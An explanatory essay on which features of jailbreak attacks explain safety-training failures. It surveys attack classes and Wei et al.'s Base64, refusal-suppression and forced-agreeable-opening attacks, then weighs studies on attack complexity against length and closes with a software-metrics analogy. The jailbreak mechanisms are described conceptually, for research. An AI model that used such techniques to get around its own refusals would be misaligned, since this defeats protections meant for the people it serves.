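# Which features of jailbreak attacks explain why safety training fails

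## Safety training, jailbreaks and what it means to explain a failure

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests (safety training). Safety training works on most plainly worded harmful requests but fails on some that people have reworded to get around it. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

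Many well-known jailbreaks are elaborate, but their intricacy may not be what defeats the training. Elaborate prompts also tend to be long, they often come from people who tried many times, and the ones that reach the public are mostly the ones that worked. Finding out which of these factors matters requires a fairly exact definition of "the training failed because of X".

### How a model learns to refuse

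Traditional safety training teaches a model to answer acceptable requests in full and decline the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Developers attached a written safety policy to each prompt, had a model reason about the policy and answer, and used a second model to discard unsafe answers. They then trained on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learned to apply the policy without seeing it. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing when it should.

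A model trained this way learns a boundary between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse, and rewording a request can move it across that boundary. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered the one written in neutral engineering language and refused the other, which hinted slightly more at bad intent.

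For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its safety training to judge the model's answer instead of the prompt. The reward became the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the kind of safety training, and ran both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version trained the new way was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Developers now also train on attacks that other models generate, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

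### Jailbreaks and their main classes

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the definition into symbols. Start with a harmful request P that the model M refuses. The attacker applies a transformation T and submits T(P). A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then compares the answer with P, and the attack succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true.

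The judge sees the original request because the transformation may have disguised it beyond recognition. Questions about the features of an attack are then questions about T. The main classes are these:

- Role-play and framing attacks put the request inside a story, a persona or a supposedly legitimate purpose.
- Encoding attacks rewrite the request in a cipher or some other form that the model can decode.
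- Optimised strings are pieces of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that a search program picks because they make a harmful answer more probable.
- Long-context attacks fill the prompt with many demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants, and by the account in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) they succeed more often as the demonstrations multiply.
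- Multi-turn attacks steer the model towards the harmful answer over the course of a conversation.
- Repeated sampling submits a request again and again, often with small random changes, until one answer gets through.

Repeated sampling is more a procedure than a kind of text, and an attacker can combine it with any other class of attack. The classes also overlap in other ways. Xu and colleagues classify each attack by its dominant mechanism, so an attack labelled "role-play" may also contain formatting rules, an encoded passage and a lot of padding.

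The most recent broad comparison is from the industry consortium MLCommons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested single-prompt attacks on eight models with publicly available weights. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, averaged across the models. The rate was between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding and for other attacks that alter the surface of the request or bluntly tell the model to drop its rules. The analysis included only eleven attacks, so the ranking applies to particular implementations more than to whole classes. The rates are also rough, because the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless answers.

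### Failures of training and failures of filters

A deployed chatbot has defences besides its safety training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the layers of defence against misuse of GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abuse. Xu and colleagues divide defences more finely into five kinds, of which only fine-tuning is safety training: input filters, safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing text ahead of the user's), fine-tuning, interventions during generation, and output filters.

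An attack success rate for the whole product combines the effects of these layers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of attacked requests and an output filter stops three quarters of them. The product's attack success rate is then 10%. An attacker who gets the model to answer in a code that the filter cannot decode could raise the rate to as much as 40%, even though the model refuses as often as before. Someone who tested only the product would wrongly conclude that the code had defeated safety training. They could also miss a real failure of training, because an attack that breaks the training every time still scores zero if the filter catches every answer.

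Some developers now report how well the model resists jailbreaks on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes that these tests measure only one layer of protection. In the cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. The MLCommons benchmark, by contrast, tests whatever system is behind the interface, with or without guardrails, and Maple and colleagues expect systems with guardrails to look more resilient than bare models.

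### Two explanations from 2023

Most accounts of why safety training itself fails still start from *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two failure modes. They built attacks based on each and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which newer models have long since replaced. The main test set had 32 harmful requests.

Under competing objectives, the model's training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. One attack used an instruction to begin the reply with a phrase of eager agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then unlikely to come next. GPT-4 complied with 7 of the 32 requests under this attack, and with 2 when Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting. Another attack used rules that excluded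 the usual wording of a refusal. It succeeded on 8 requests, and on none when the rules were inverted. The counts are small, but each comparison keeps the form of the prompt and changes its content.

Mismatched generalization means that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can read and answer requests in forms where it never learned to refuse. The main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 complied with 11 of 32 requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64, 3 when only the request was, and 2 when only the answer was. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied once and gave 29 unclear answers, apparently because it could not follow the encoding.

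Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of these closed models and called their confirmation indirect. The two ideas still have roughly that status. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a "prominent hypothesis", and researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail.

They have different implications for attack complexity, which is how intricate the attacker's text is, measured for example by how hard it is to predict or compress. If competing objectives fully explain why jailbreaks work, complexity should have no effect by itself. Success should depend on how strongly the prompt pushes against refusal, which even a single short instruction can do forcefully. Extra text should help only where it adds to that pressure, so intricate but irrelevant padding should make no difference.

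Mismatched generalization predicts a closer link between complexity and attack success, because text that is hard to predict is often unlike anything in the safety training data. Success should rise with complexity as long as the model can follow the prompt, then fall once it cannot. The link should also disappear for any form of attack that safety training comes to cover, however complex. Maple and colleagues suggest that their low encoding scores may reflect models failing to decode the prompts, which would look like robustness, but their data cannot settle the question. Some evidence suggests that safety training now generalizes further than it did in 2023. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra across its fixed jailbreak tests, and half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

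The strongest attacks in Wei and colleagues' experiments were combinations. One that joined the agreeable opening, the ban on refusal wording and Base64 succeeded on 18 of 32 requests to GPT-4, and a version with more ingredients succeeded on 30. The combinations did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Combining techniques makes a prompt more complex, but it also adds pressure and length and moves the prompt further from the training data, so the GPT-4 results do not by themselves show that complexity matters. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks to test mismatched generalization, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together. A success there would fit the hypothesis, but the added pressure could also produce it.

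### What a causal claim is

To say that complexity causes success is to say that if complexity alone changed, compliance would change. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causal methods in language-model security, give the standard measure, the average causal effect:

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)].

Here x is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 if not, y is 1 if the model complies, and E is an average. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that an experimenter sets the feature instead of just observing it. Without "do", the formula compares prompts that already have the feature with prompts that don't, and those may differ in other ways too.

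The experiment is easy for a single token (a word or piece of a word). Zhao and colleagues describe replacing one token with neutral filler and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Complexity is harder to isolate because it is hard to make a prompt more complex without also changing its length or meaning.

Someone might post a 900-word role-play prompt online because it worked, after rewriting and resubmitting it sixty times. Its success alone would not show whether the role-play or the length was the cause.

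A jailbreak writer's persistence is a possible confounder, meaning a common cause of both a feature and the outcome. Persistent writers add scene-setting and rules with each rewrite, which makes their prompts longer, and they also get more chances to succeed. Across many such writers, long prompts would succeed more often even if length had no effect.

Prompt length may also be a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Role-play needs characters and a setting, which make the prompt longer. If length itself weakens refusal, part of role-play's effect comes from the added length. A mediator can also be part of the model's internal state, such as the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose strength correlates with refusal.

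A moderator is a variable that changes how strong an effect is, and the model's own training is the obvious candidate here. In tests by Wei and colleagues, one popular role-play prompt succeeded on 31 of 32 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24 of 32 to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Averaging the results across the three models would hide these differences.

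The author also posted the prompt because it worked. This produces a selection effect, an association that arises or changes because of which cases enter the data. A collection of successes has no failures to compare them with, and uneven selection can even create a false pattern. Suppose 100 role-play prompts and 100 plain ones exist, and 20 of each work. If people post all the role-play prompts because they are fun to read, but post plain ones only if they work, the archive will show a 20% success rate for role-play prompts and 100% for plain ones. OpenAI describes a real case in its system card, where attacker models had built the fixed test prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models' low refusal rates were to be expected.

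### Total effect, direct effect and prediction

Because role-play lengthens a prompt, "the effect of role-play" can mean two quantities. The total effect is the change in compliance when someone turns a plain request into role-play and lets the prompt get longer. The direct effect, with respect to length, is the change when the length stays fixed. Suppose a bare request gets compliance in 5% of trials, a 900-word role-play version in 35%, and the same request inside 900 words of neutral prose in 15%. The total effect is 30 percentage points, and the direct effect at 900 words is 20. The direct effect might be smaller at 20 words, since a story may need more words than that to affect compliance.

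An attacker choosing a method or a developer estimating exposure mostly needs to know the total effect of role-play, including any effect it has by making prompts longer. The direct effect, which excludes length, matters to anyone asking whether role-play itself helps an attack succeed. Statistical adjustment for length is meant to estimate the direct effect, so it removes the part of the total effect that comes through length. In observational data, it can get even the direct effect wrong, because an attacker's persistence affects both length and success, and hardly any dataset of prompts records persistence.

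The MLCommons benchmark estimates the total effect of jailbreak attacks by sending each request to the same model with and without the attack, under the same settings. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but the comparison does not show which property of the attacks caused the increase. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, and Maple and colleagues could not determine whether those models had recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or given disguised answers that the judge misread.

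Researchers can also bypass part of a model. In *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2023) ran a model normally and then with one layer bypassed, and took the absolute difference between the outputs as that layer's indirect effect. The absolute value shows that a layer affects the output, but not whether it pushes towards refusal or away from it.

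A feature can predict whether a jailbreak succeeds without having any of these effects. If persistent attackers write longer prompts and also succeed more often, a filter that flags long prompts will catch many attacks, but lengthening a failed prompt will not make it work. Conversely, if every prompt in a collection uses role-play, role-play cannot predict which ones succeed, even if it helps cause their success. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues report that features from their causal analysis detect jailbreaks and other threats with over 95% accuracy. That figure measures prediction, while their evidence for causation comes from separate experiments in which altering components of the model changed its safety behaviour.

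## Attack complexity and its observed link with success

Two research teams looked for a link between attack complexity and harm in large collections of conversations, and one found a link while the other found almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured complexity and what they counted as a success.

### Measuring length and complexity

Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, treat a conversation as a series of user messages u₁, u₂, …, uₙ with a model reply after each, and measure only the user's side. Conversational length is the total amount of text the user writes:

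CL = L(u₁) + L(u₂) + … + L(uₙ).

L can be measured in characters, tokens or bits. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France and then for its population might type 53 characters, which is 424 bits at eight bits per character.

Conversational complexity is the Kolmogorov complexity of the same text, meaning the length of the shortest computer program that would output it. A very short program can print one word a thousand times, so that text is long but simple. A thousand random letters have no such shortcut. Each message counts only for what it adds to the conversation so far, written h:

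CC = K(u₁) + K(u₂ | h₁) + … + K(uₙ | hₙ₋₁).

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so Burden and colleagues estimate it with a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2. The model gives a probability for each token in the user's messages, and an ideal compressor using those probabilities would need about −log₂ p bits to store a token of probability p. The estimate is the sum:

CC ≈ −Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it).

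A token to which LLaMA-2 assigned a probability of 50% adds one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten. LLaMA-2 only supplies these probabilities, and the model under attack can be a different one.

Burden and colleagues illustrate the difference between length and complexity with three short conversations that all lead to the same dangerous answer. The figures are in bits, and the last four columns give different estimates of complexity.

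| Conversation | Length | zlib | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long fictional scenario | 2,224 | 1,480 | 354 | 313 | 352 |
| A short string in code | 128 | 128 | 108 | 115 | 134 |
| Two plain messages | 504 | 408 | 103 | 100 | 115 |

The two plain messages are almost four times as long as the coded string but slightly less complex by all three language models' estimates. By the estimate of zlib, a file compressor with no built-in model of English, they are more complex than the coded string. The fictional scenario has the highest total complexity but is the most predictable per character. By LLaMA-2's estimate, it has about 0.16 bits of complexity per bit of text, compared with just over 1 for the coded string.

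The measure also changes with the subject of a conversation. Burden and colleagues tracked it through a 2023 conversation in which the journalist Kevin Roose drew disturbing replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Complexity jumped when Roose raised the idea of a hidden "shadow self" and dropped when he returned to ordinary topics. Length may explain part of the jump, because the measure is a sum over tokens and his probing questions were longer than his early factual ones.

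Other common measures mostly remove the effect of text length by dividing by it. A compression ratio compares a text's compressed size with its original size. The type-token ratio, a measure of lexical diversity, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Readability formulas estimate how much schooling a reader needs, mainly from the length of words and sentences. A rambling story in short, common words would score high on summed complexity and low on all three.

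Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, computed a dozen measures on real chats and found that most pairs were barely correlated. Longer texts tended to have lower type-token ratios and lower scores on LZW, a compression measure. Creo and colleagues took this to mean that longer texts were less redundant. That interpretation seems to conflict with their convention that higher scores mean greater complexity, since a lower type-token ratio means more repetition.

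### The link in red-teaming conversations

Burden and colleagues applied their two measures to data from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, paid 324 crowdworkers to make AI assistants behave badly and collected 38,961 conversations. The models are far behind current ones, but the data is useful because every worker was supposed to be attacking and was randomly assigned a model without knowing which one it was.

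There were four types of model:

- The plain model had one example conversation to set the format and no safety measure.
- The context distillation model learned to imitate a model whose prompt contained 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues found it no harder to attack than the plain one.
- The RLHF model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) went through training that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. This is the closest of the four to modern safety training.
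- The rejection sampling model wrote 16 answers and showed the worker only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful, so it worked more like a filter.

The scoring model rated every reply for harmlessness, and Ganguli and colleagues gave each conversation the score of its worst reply. Burden and colleagues then labelled the worst-scoring fifth of conversations harmful and the best-scoring fifth harmless, and left the middle 60% out of their main comparisons.

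The harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Complexity and length correlated at 0.949 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so length accounts for about 90% of the variation in complexity. Complexity can vary independently of length, as in the three examples, but it hardly did when crowdworkers typed ordinary English. Unless the analysis adjusts for length, a finding about complexity in this data could just as well be about length.

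Some of the link may come from the scoring. If every reply had a 10% chance of being harmful, whatever the user wrote, a one-turn conversation would contain a harmful reply 10% of the time and a four-turn conversation 34% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns but did not require them, and most conversations had one to four. Workers may also have decided when to stop based on whether the attack had already worked.

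Burden and colleagues next trained a separate predictor for each type of model, using only length and complexity as inputs. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also report the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better. The last column gives the Brier score of a predictor that always outputs the base rate, the overall share of harmful conversations.

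| Model type | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,401 | 361 | 0.818 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Context distillation | 6,211 | 1,385 | 0.737 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| RLHF | 158 | 3,580 | 0.622 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Rejection sampling | 22 | 2,467 | 0.455 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Harmful conversations tend to be longer and more complex, and this link is strongest for the plain model, which had no safety training. Burden and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been working around safety measures, but that can't explain the link in the plain model. Perhaps the plain model stayed harmless mainly when a worker asked for very little, and workers who asked for little also wrote little.

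### Base rates and extreme fifths

AUROC falls from 0.818 to 0.455 as defences get stronger, but the last figure is based on only 22 harmful conversations, too few to show that the link weakens. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for 0.455 at roughly 0.34 to 0.57, a range consistent with no link or a weak one.

The RLHF result is more informative. With 158 harmful cases, the same approximation gives an AUROC range of 0.57 to 0.67, which is above chance but well below the plain model's 0.80 to 0.84. The RLHF predictor still had a slightly worse Brier score than predicting the base rate alone. Rare harmful cases leave a predictor less to learn from, though they do not in themselves lower AUROC.

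The cut-offs make the four figures hard to compare. In the table, the harmful and harmless conversations each add up to a fifth of the whole dataset, so Burden and colleagues must have selected them from all four types of model together. About 98% of the harmful conversations came from the plain and context distillation models, and 78% of the harmless ones came from the other two. A pooled comparison of harmful and harmless conversations therefore largely compares weakly defended models with better defended ones.

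Separate predictors for each model avoid that mixing but use the same cut-offs. The plain model's predictor compares the worst 27% of its conversations with the best 7%, while the RLHF model's compares the worst 2% with the best 45%. This difference could explain some of the drop in AUROC between the two.

Leaving out the middle of the harm range also makes a link look stronger. If harm and length followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, length would predict harm with an AUROC of about 0.64 when the data are split at median harm, and about 0.73 when only the most and least harmful fifths are kept. The base-rate Brier scores in the table match the counts beside them, so the predictors were evidently given only the extremes too.

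Conversations that fall between harmless and harmful may not fit the trend. Burden and colleagues fitted power laws to the distributions of conversation length and complexity, where a smaller exponent means that very high values are less rare. For length, the exponent was 13.8 for harmless conversations, 5.2 for harmful ones and 4.6 for those in between. The exponents for complexity followed the same order, with smaller gaps. Among very long conversations, harm therefore does not seem to rise steadily with length.

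Burden and colleagues were more interested in the simplest conversation that produces harm, because harmful answers are most accessible when a short, obvious question is enough to get them. That conversation's complexity was 43.7 bits for the plain model, 52.5 for context distillation, 56.8 for RLHF and 73.5 for rejection sampling. They take the rise as a sign that the safety measures helped, but warn that the samples are small. The lowest of 22 values will usually be higher than the lowest of 1,401, so the small sample alone could explain much of the rejection sampling figure. Still, a single blunt question was enough to get a harmful answer from the RLHF model.

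### The link in everyday conversations

Creo and colleagues gathered 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Most came from LMSYS and WildChat, two large collections of ordinary chatbot use. The smaller datasets included conversations from two public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. The researchers labeled a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant scored above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity measure (36,288 cases), a failed jailbreak if only the user did (73,941), and normal otherwise.

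They analysed a sample of 103,981 conversations, drawing up to 10,000 of each label from each dataset. Every difference was statistically significant, which means little with this much data, so they relied on an effect size called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

Delta is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 when every value in the first group exceeds every value in the second. It averaged 0.016 over 36 comparisons (twelve measures, three pairs of groups). Positive and negative values cancel in that average, so the individual results are a better guide. Of the 36 results, 33 were below 0.15 in absolute value, which Creo and colleagues treat as negligible.

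The three exceptions all compared successful jailbreaks with normal conversations. The jailbreaks had more words (0.20), a lower type-token ratio (−0.18) and lower LZW complexity (−0.16). By the last two measures they were slightly simpler, which their extra length could explain, since longer texts repeat more words.

Cliff's delta converts directly into an AUROC:

AUROC = (δ + 1) / 2.

A delta of 0.20 is therefore an AUROC of 0.60. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed jailbreak, choosing the longer text would identify the successful one about 60% of the time. The plain model's AUROC of 0.818 in the red-teaming data corresponds to a delta of 0.64.

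Explaining why safety training fails requires comparing successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. Creo and colleagues made this comparison and found only negligible differences on all twelve measures. Comparing attacks with ordinary conversations answers a different question. If attacks averaged 500 words whether or not they worked, and ordinary chats averaged 100, length would help identify attacks but would not help predict which ones succeed. *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of prompts shared online, found that jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as regular prompts, but it had no failed attacks for comparison.

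Complexity varied more with a conversation's source than with its outcome. Between the two DEF CON events, delta reached an absolute value of 0.45 for length and 0.39 for LZW complexity. Some datasets were too small to supply 10,000 conversations per label, so the three groups contain different mixtures of sources. This could hide a difference between the groups or create one.

### What a toxicity score misses

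Toxicity classifiers detect insults, threats and sexual content. Under Creo and colleagues' rule, a conversation in which a polite attacker gets working instructions for something dangerous could count as normal, because neither side has written anything toxic. If a user swears at a chatbot and gets a courteous reply, the conversation counts as a failed jailbreak. If both sides are obscene, it counts as a success, even if the model would never have refused.

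*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often toxicity detection tools catch jailbreaks. The team labelled 10,166 user prompts from a public chatbot demo, partly by hand, and marked those that tried to trick the chatbot with seemingly harmless text. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.5% of these jailbreaks, the Perspective tool 1.2%, and a model trained on comments from Jigsaw 4.7%. Jigsaw is also the source of training data for Detoxify, the classifier that Creo and colleagues mostly used. The tools were worst at detecting disguised requests, where complexity might matter most.

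Different classifiers would also produce different groups. In *WildChat* (2024), the paper behind one of the two large datasets, Detoxify flags 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI's tool flags 6.05%, but both flag only 3.73%. Of the turns OpenAI's tool flags, 88.5% are sexual. Attack success rates also depend on the scoring method. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in low-resource languages had an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a model judge.

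Wrong labels tend to make real differences look smaller. If only a third of the "successful jailbreaks" were genuine and the rest resembled the failed attempts, a true delta of 0.45 would be measured as 0.15. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence about toxic conversations, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general.

### How both studies can be right

Differences in how complexity is measured explain much of the conflict. Burden and colleagues add up the unpredictability of everything the user writes, while Creo and colleagues use a mean. Suppose two users write equally predictable messages of 50 bits each, but one sends two messages and the other sends eight. Their summed complexity is 100 and 400 bits, but their mean is the same. If longer conversations are more likely to turn harmful, harm will then be linked to summed complexity but not to the mean.

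In the red-teaming data, success is linked with a measure that is nearly the same as length, and the largest effect in the everyday data is length itself. Neither study shows that successful attackers write text that is harder to predict word for word. The two effects are also closer in size than the headline results suggest. The AUROC was 0.622 for the RLHF model and 0.60 for length when comparing successful jailbreaks with normal conversation. Both links are weak, and the similarity between the two numbers is partly coincidence because they compare different groups.

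Both studies could also miss a real effect of complexity. People may save elaborate prompts for requests that a model has already refused. Complex attacks would then be used on harder requests, and could succeed no more often than simple ones even if complexity helped.

Creo and colleagues conclude more broadly that human attackers have reached a practical ceiling of complexity and that safety training can catch up with them. User complexity did stay roughly constant in the WildChat data, but those data cover only what ordinary users wrote in those years. They don't show how complex attacks written by other AI models can become, and developers such as OpenAI now use such attacks in testing.

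Comparisons between attack methods also give little support to a simple link between complexity and success. In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a widely shared role-play prompt averaged 383 tokens and got harmful answers to 41% of forbidden questions across five open-weight models. Another method used far less text but many more attempts. It tried each bare question, averaging 15 tokens, under 50 different generation settings and succeeded on 68% of the questions across the same models.

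Attack success is also linked to the complexity of the harmful request itself, before any attack changes it. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports that, with no jailbreak applied, models gave harmful answers to 50% of complex requests and 39% of simple ones. Across the jailbreaks tested, the rate for complex requests was on average about 9 percentage points higher. This gap does not show that making a simple request more complicated would get a model to answer it, because the two sets ask for different things and the harmful purpose may be less obvious in a complicated question.

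## What software defect prediction learned about size

Complexity and length were hard to separate in Anthropic's red-teaming data, and software engineers have argued about a very similar problem for decades. Complicated code tends to have more faults than simple code, but it also tends to be longer, and researchers disagree about when to adjust for length.

### Faults, classes and metrics

Software defect prediction uses measurements of code, called metrics, to estimate which parts of a program are likely to contain faults. Much of the dispute about size concerns object-oriented programs, whose code is organized into classes. A class combines data with the procedures, called methods, that work on it. A banking program might have one class for accounts and another for customers.

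Four metrics come up repeatedly:

- Lines of code measure the size of a class, usually without comments.
- Coupling between objects is the number of other classes that a class uses or that use it.
- Weighted methods per class counts the methods in a class, often giving more weight to methods with more branches.
- Response for a class counts the methods in a class plus the methods that they call directly.

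The last three are supposed to measure complexity. The theory is that people struggle to understand a class with many parts and connections and so make more mistakes in it.

*The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) distinguishes two uses for these metrics. Testers can use them to decide where to look for faults, which only requires that the metrics predict faults. Managers can use them to set design rules, such as a maximum amount of coupling, but such a rule only helps if high coupling causes faults.

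### How size can create an association

Researchers in this field usually measure association with an odds ratio. If a proportion p of classes is faulty, the odds of a fault are p / (1 − p). The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no association.

Take an invented program with 400 classes, half of them small and half large:

| Classes | Loosely coupled, faulty | Tightly coupled, faulty | Odds ratio |
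|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 of 180 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| Large | 8 of 20 | 72 of 180 | 1 |
| All | 26 of 200 | 74 of 200 | 3.9 |

The crude odds ratio, which ignores size, is

(74 / 126) ÷ (26 / 174) ≈ 3.9.

Whatever their coupling, 10% of small classes and 40% of large ones are faulty. The tightly coupled group has a higher fault rate overall because 90% of its classes are large, compared with 10% of the loosely coupled group. Someone who saw only the bottom row would therefore conclude that tight coupling goes with a much higher risk of faults, without seeing that class size explains the difference.

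### The telecommunications study

El Emam and colleagues looked for this pattern in 174 classes of a telecommunications system written in the language C++. Failures reported by users had led developers to faults in 70 of the classes. For each metric, the researchers fitted one model with the metric alone and another that added size:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × metric + β₂ × lines of code.

From β₁ they calculated how much the odds of a fault multiply when the metric rises by one standard deviation, σ. That factor is e^(β₁σ), and in the second model it applies to classes of equal size. Four metrics had a statistically significant association with faults before the adjustment:

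| Metric | Correlation with size | Odds ratio without size | Odds ratio with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Response for a class | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling between objects | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

None of the four was significant once size was in the model. Size was significant every time, with odds ratios between 1.9 and 2.8. El Emam and colleagues concluded that earlier studies might have shown little more than that large classes have more faults, and urged researchers to control for size. A journal version followed in 2001.

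The adjusted estimates are imprecise, though. When two variables correlate at 0.88, few classes are high on one and low on the other, so the data contain little information about their separate effects. The p-value for weighted methods implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9 for the adjusted odds ratio, which includes the unadjusted 1.74. For coupling, the interval is about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes the unadjusted 1.39. The results are consistent with the metrics having no association with faults after adjusting for size, but they do not rule out a substantial one.

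El Emam and colleagues reanalysed data on 32 classes from another telecommunications system and found that six design metrics, including the number of attributes in a class, remained associated with defects after adjustment for size. They also checked whether the skill of individual programmers could explain their main result. They knew the main developer for 159 of the 174 classes, and adding this information to the models did not change which associations were significant.

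### Confounder or mediator

Whether to adjust for size depends on why size and coupling are correlated. Suppose that some classes in the invented program do more than others. They need more lines, which bring more faults, and they also need to connect to more classes, but these connections cause no faults. Size is then a confounder. Reducing the coupling of every class without changing its size would prevent no faults, so the crude odds ratio of 3.9 is misleading and the adjusted ratio of 1 is correct.

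Now suppose that coupling makes classes larger. Each connection to another class requires extra code to convert data and handle errors, and that code contains faults. Size is then a mediator, and the counts in the table could be the same. If nothing else differs between the two groups, loosening the coupling of a tightly coupled class would make it smaller and reduce its risk of a fault from 37% to 13%. The adjusted odds ratio of 1 is still correct as a direct effect, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from it that coupling is harmless.

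An analyst cannot use regression to tell these two situations apart, because both can produce the same data for the 400 classes. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* explains that confounders and mediators are both associated with the supposed cause and with the outcome, and that the difference is conceptual, since only a mediator lies on the causal path between them. The analyst has to decide which one size is from other evidence, such as the order in which programmers made their decisions or an experiment that changes coupling and measures the effect on size.

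Size could also be both a confounder and a mediator. If classes that do more work need more lines, and connections add further lines, the crude estimate includes some confounding and the adjusted estimate leaves out part of the real effect. Measuring the amount of work directly and adjusting for that instead of for lines of code would solve this.

In *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, Evanco (2003) argued that size is not a confounder, because a confounder must come causally before the variable whose effect it distorts, and developers can measure many object-oriented metrics at least as early as size. This is a fair objection to adjusting for lines of code, which developers can count only after writing the code. The objection is weaker if size means how much work a class does, since designers may decide that before they settle the class's connections, and the number of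 lines partly reflects that decision.

Evanco also warned that adding size can produce a misspecified model, one whose equation does not match how the variables relate. This might happen with weighted methods per class. In a model that includes size, the coefficient for this metric describes adding a method while the number of lines stays the same. A programmer could do that only by cutting lines elsewhere in the class, and most people who ask whether extra methods cause faults do not have that change in mind.

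### Two decades of replies

Later researchers mostly repeated the comparison on more programs. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work. Zhou and colleagues (2014) ran a formal mediation test on six open-source systems and found that size accounted for much of the link between metrics and faults. They also recommended adjusting for size. Gil and Lalouche (2017) found that metrics may lose their predictive power after this adjustment.

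Earlier researchers had used principal component analysis, a method that condenses many correlated measurements into a few uncorrelated ones, to identify separate components for size, coupling and complexity. In a thesis presentation, Lalouche (2017) found that only the size component was consistent from one project to another. The others were not consistent even between versions of the same project.

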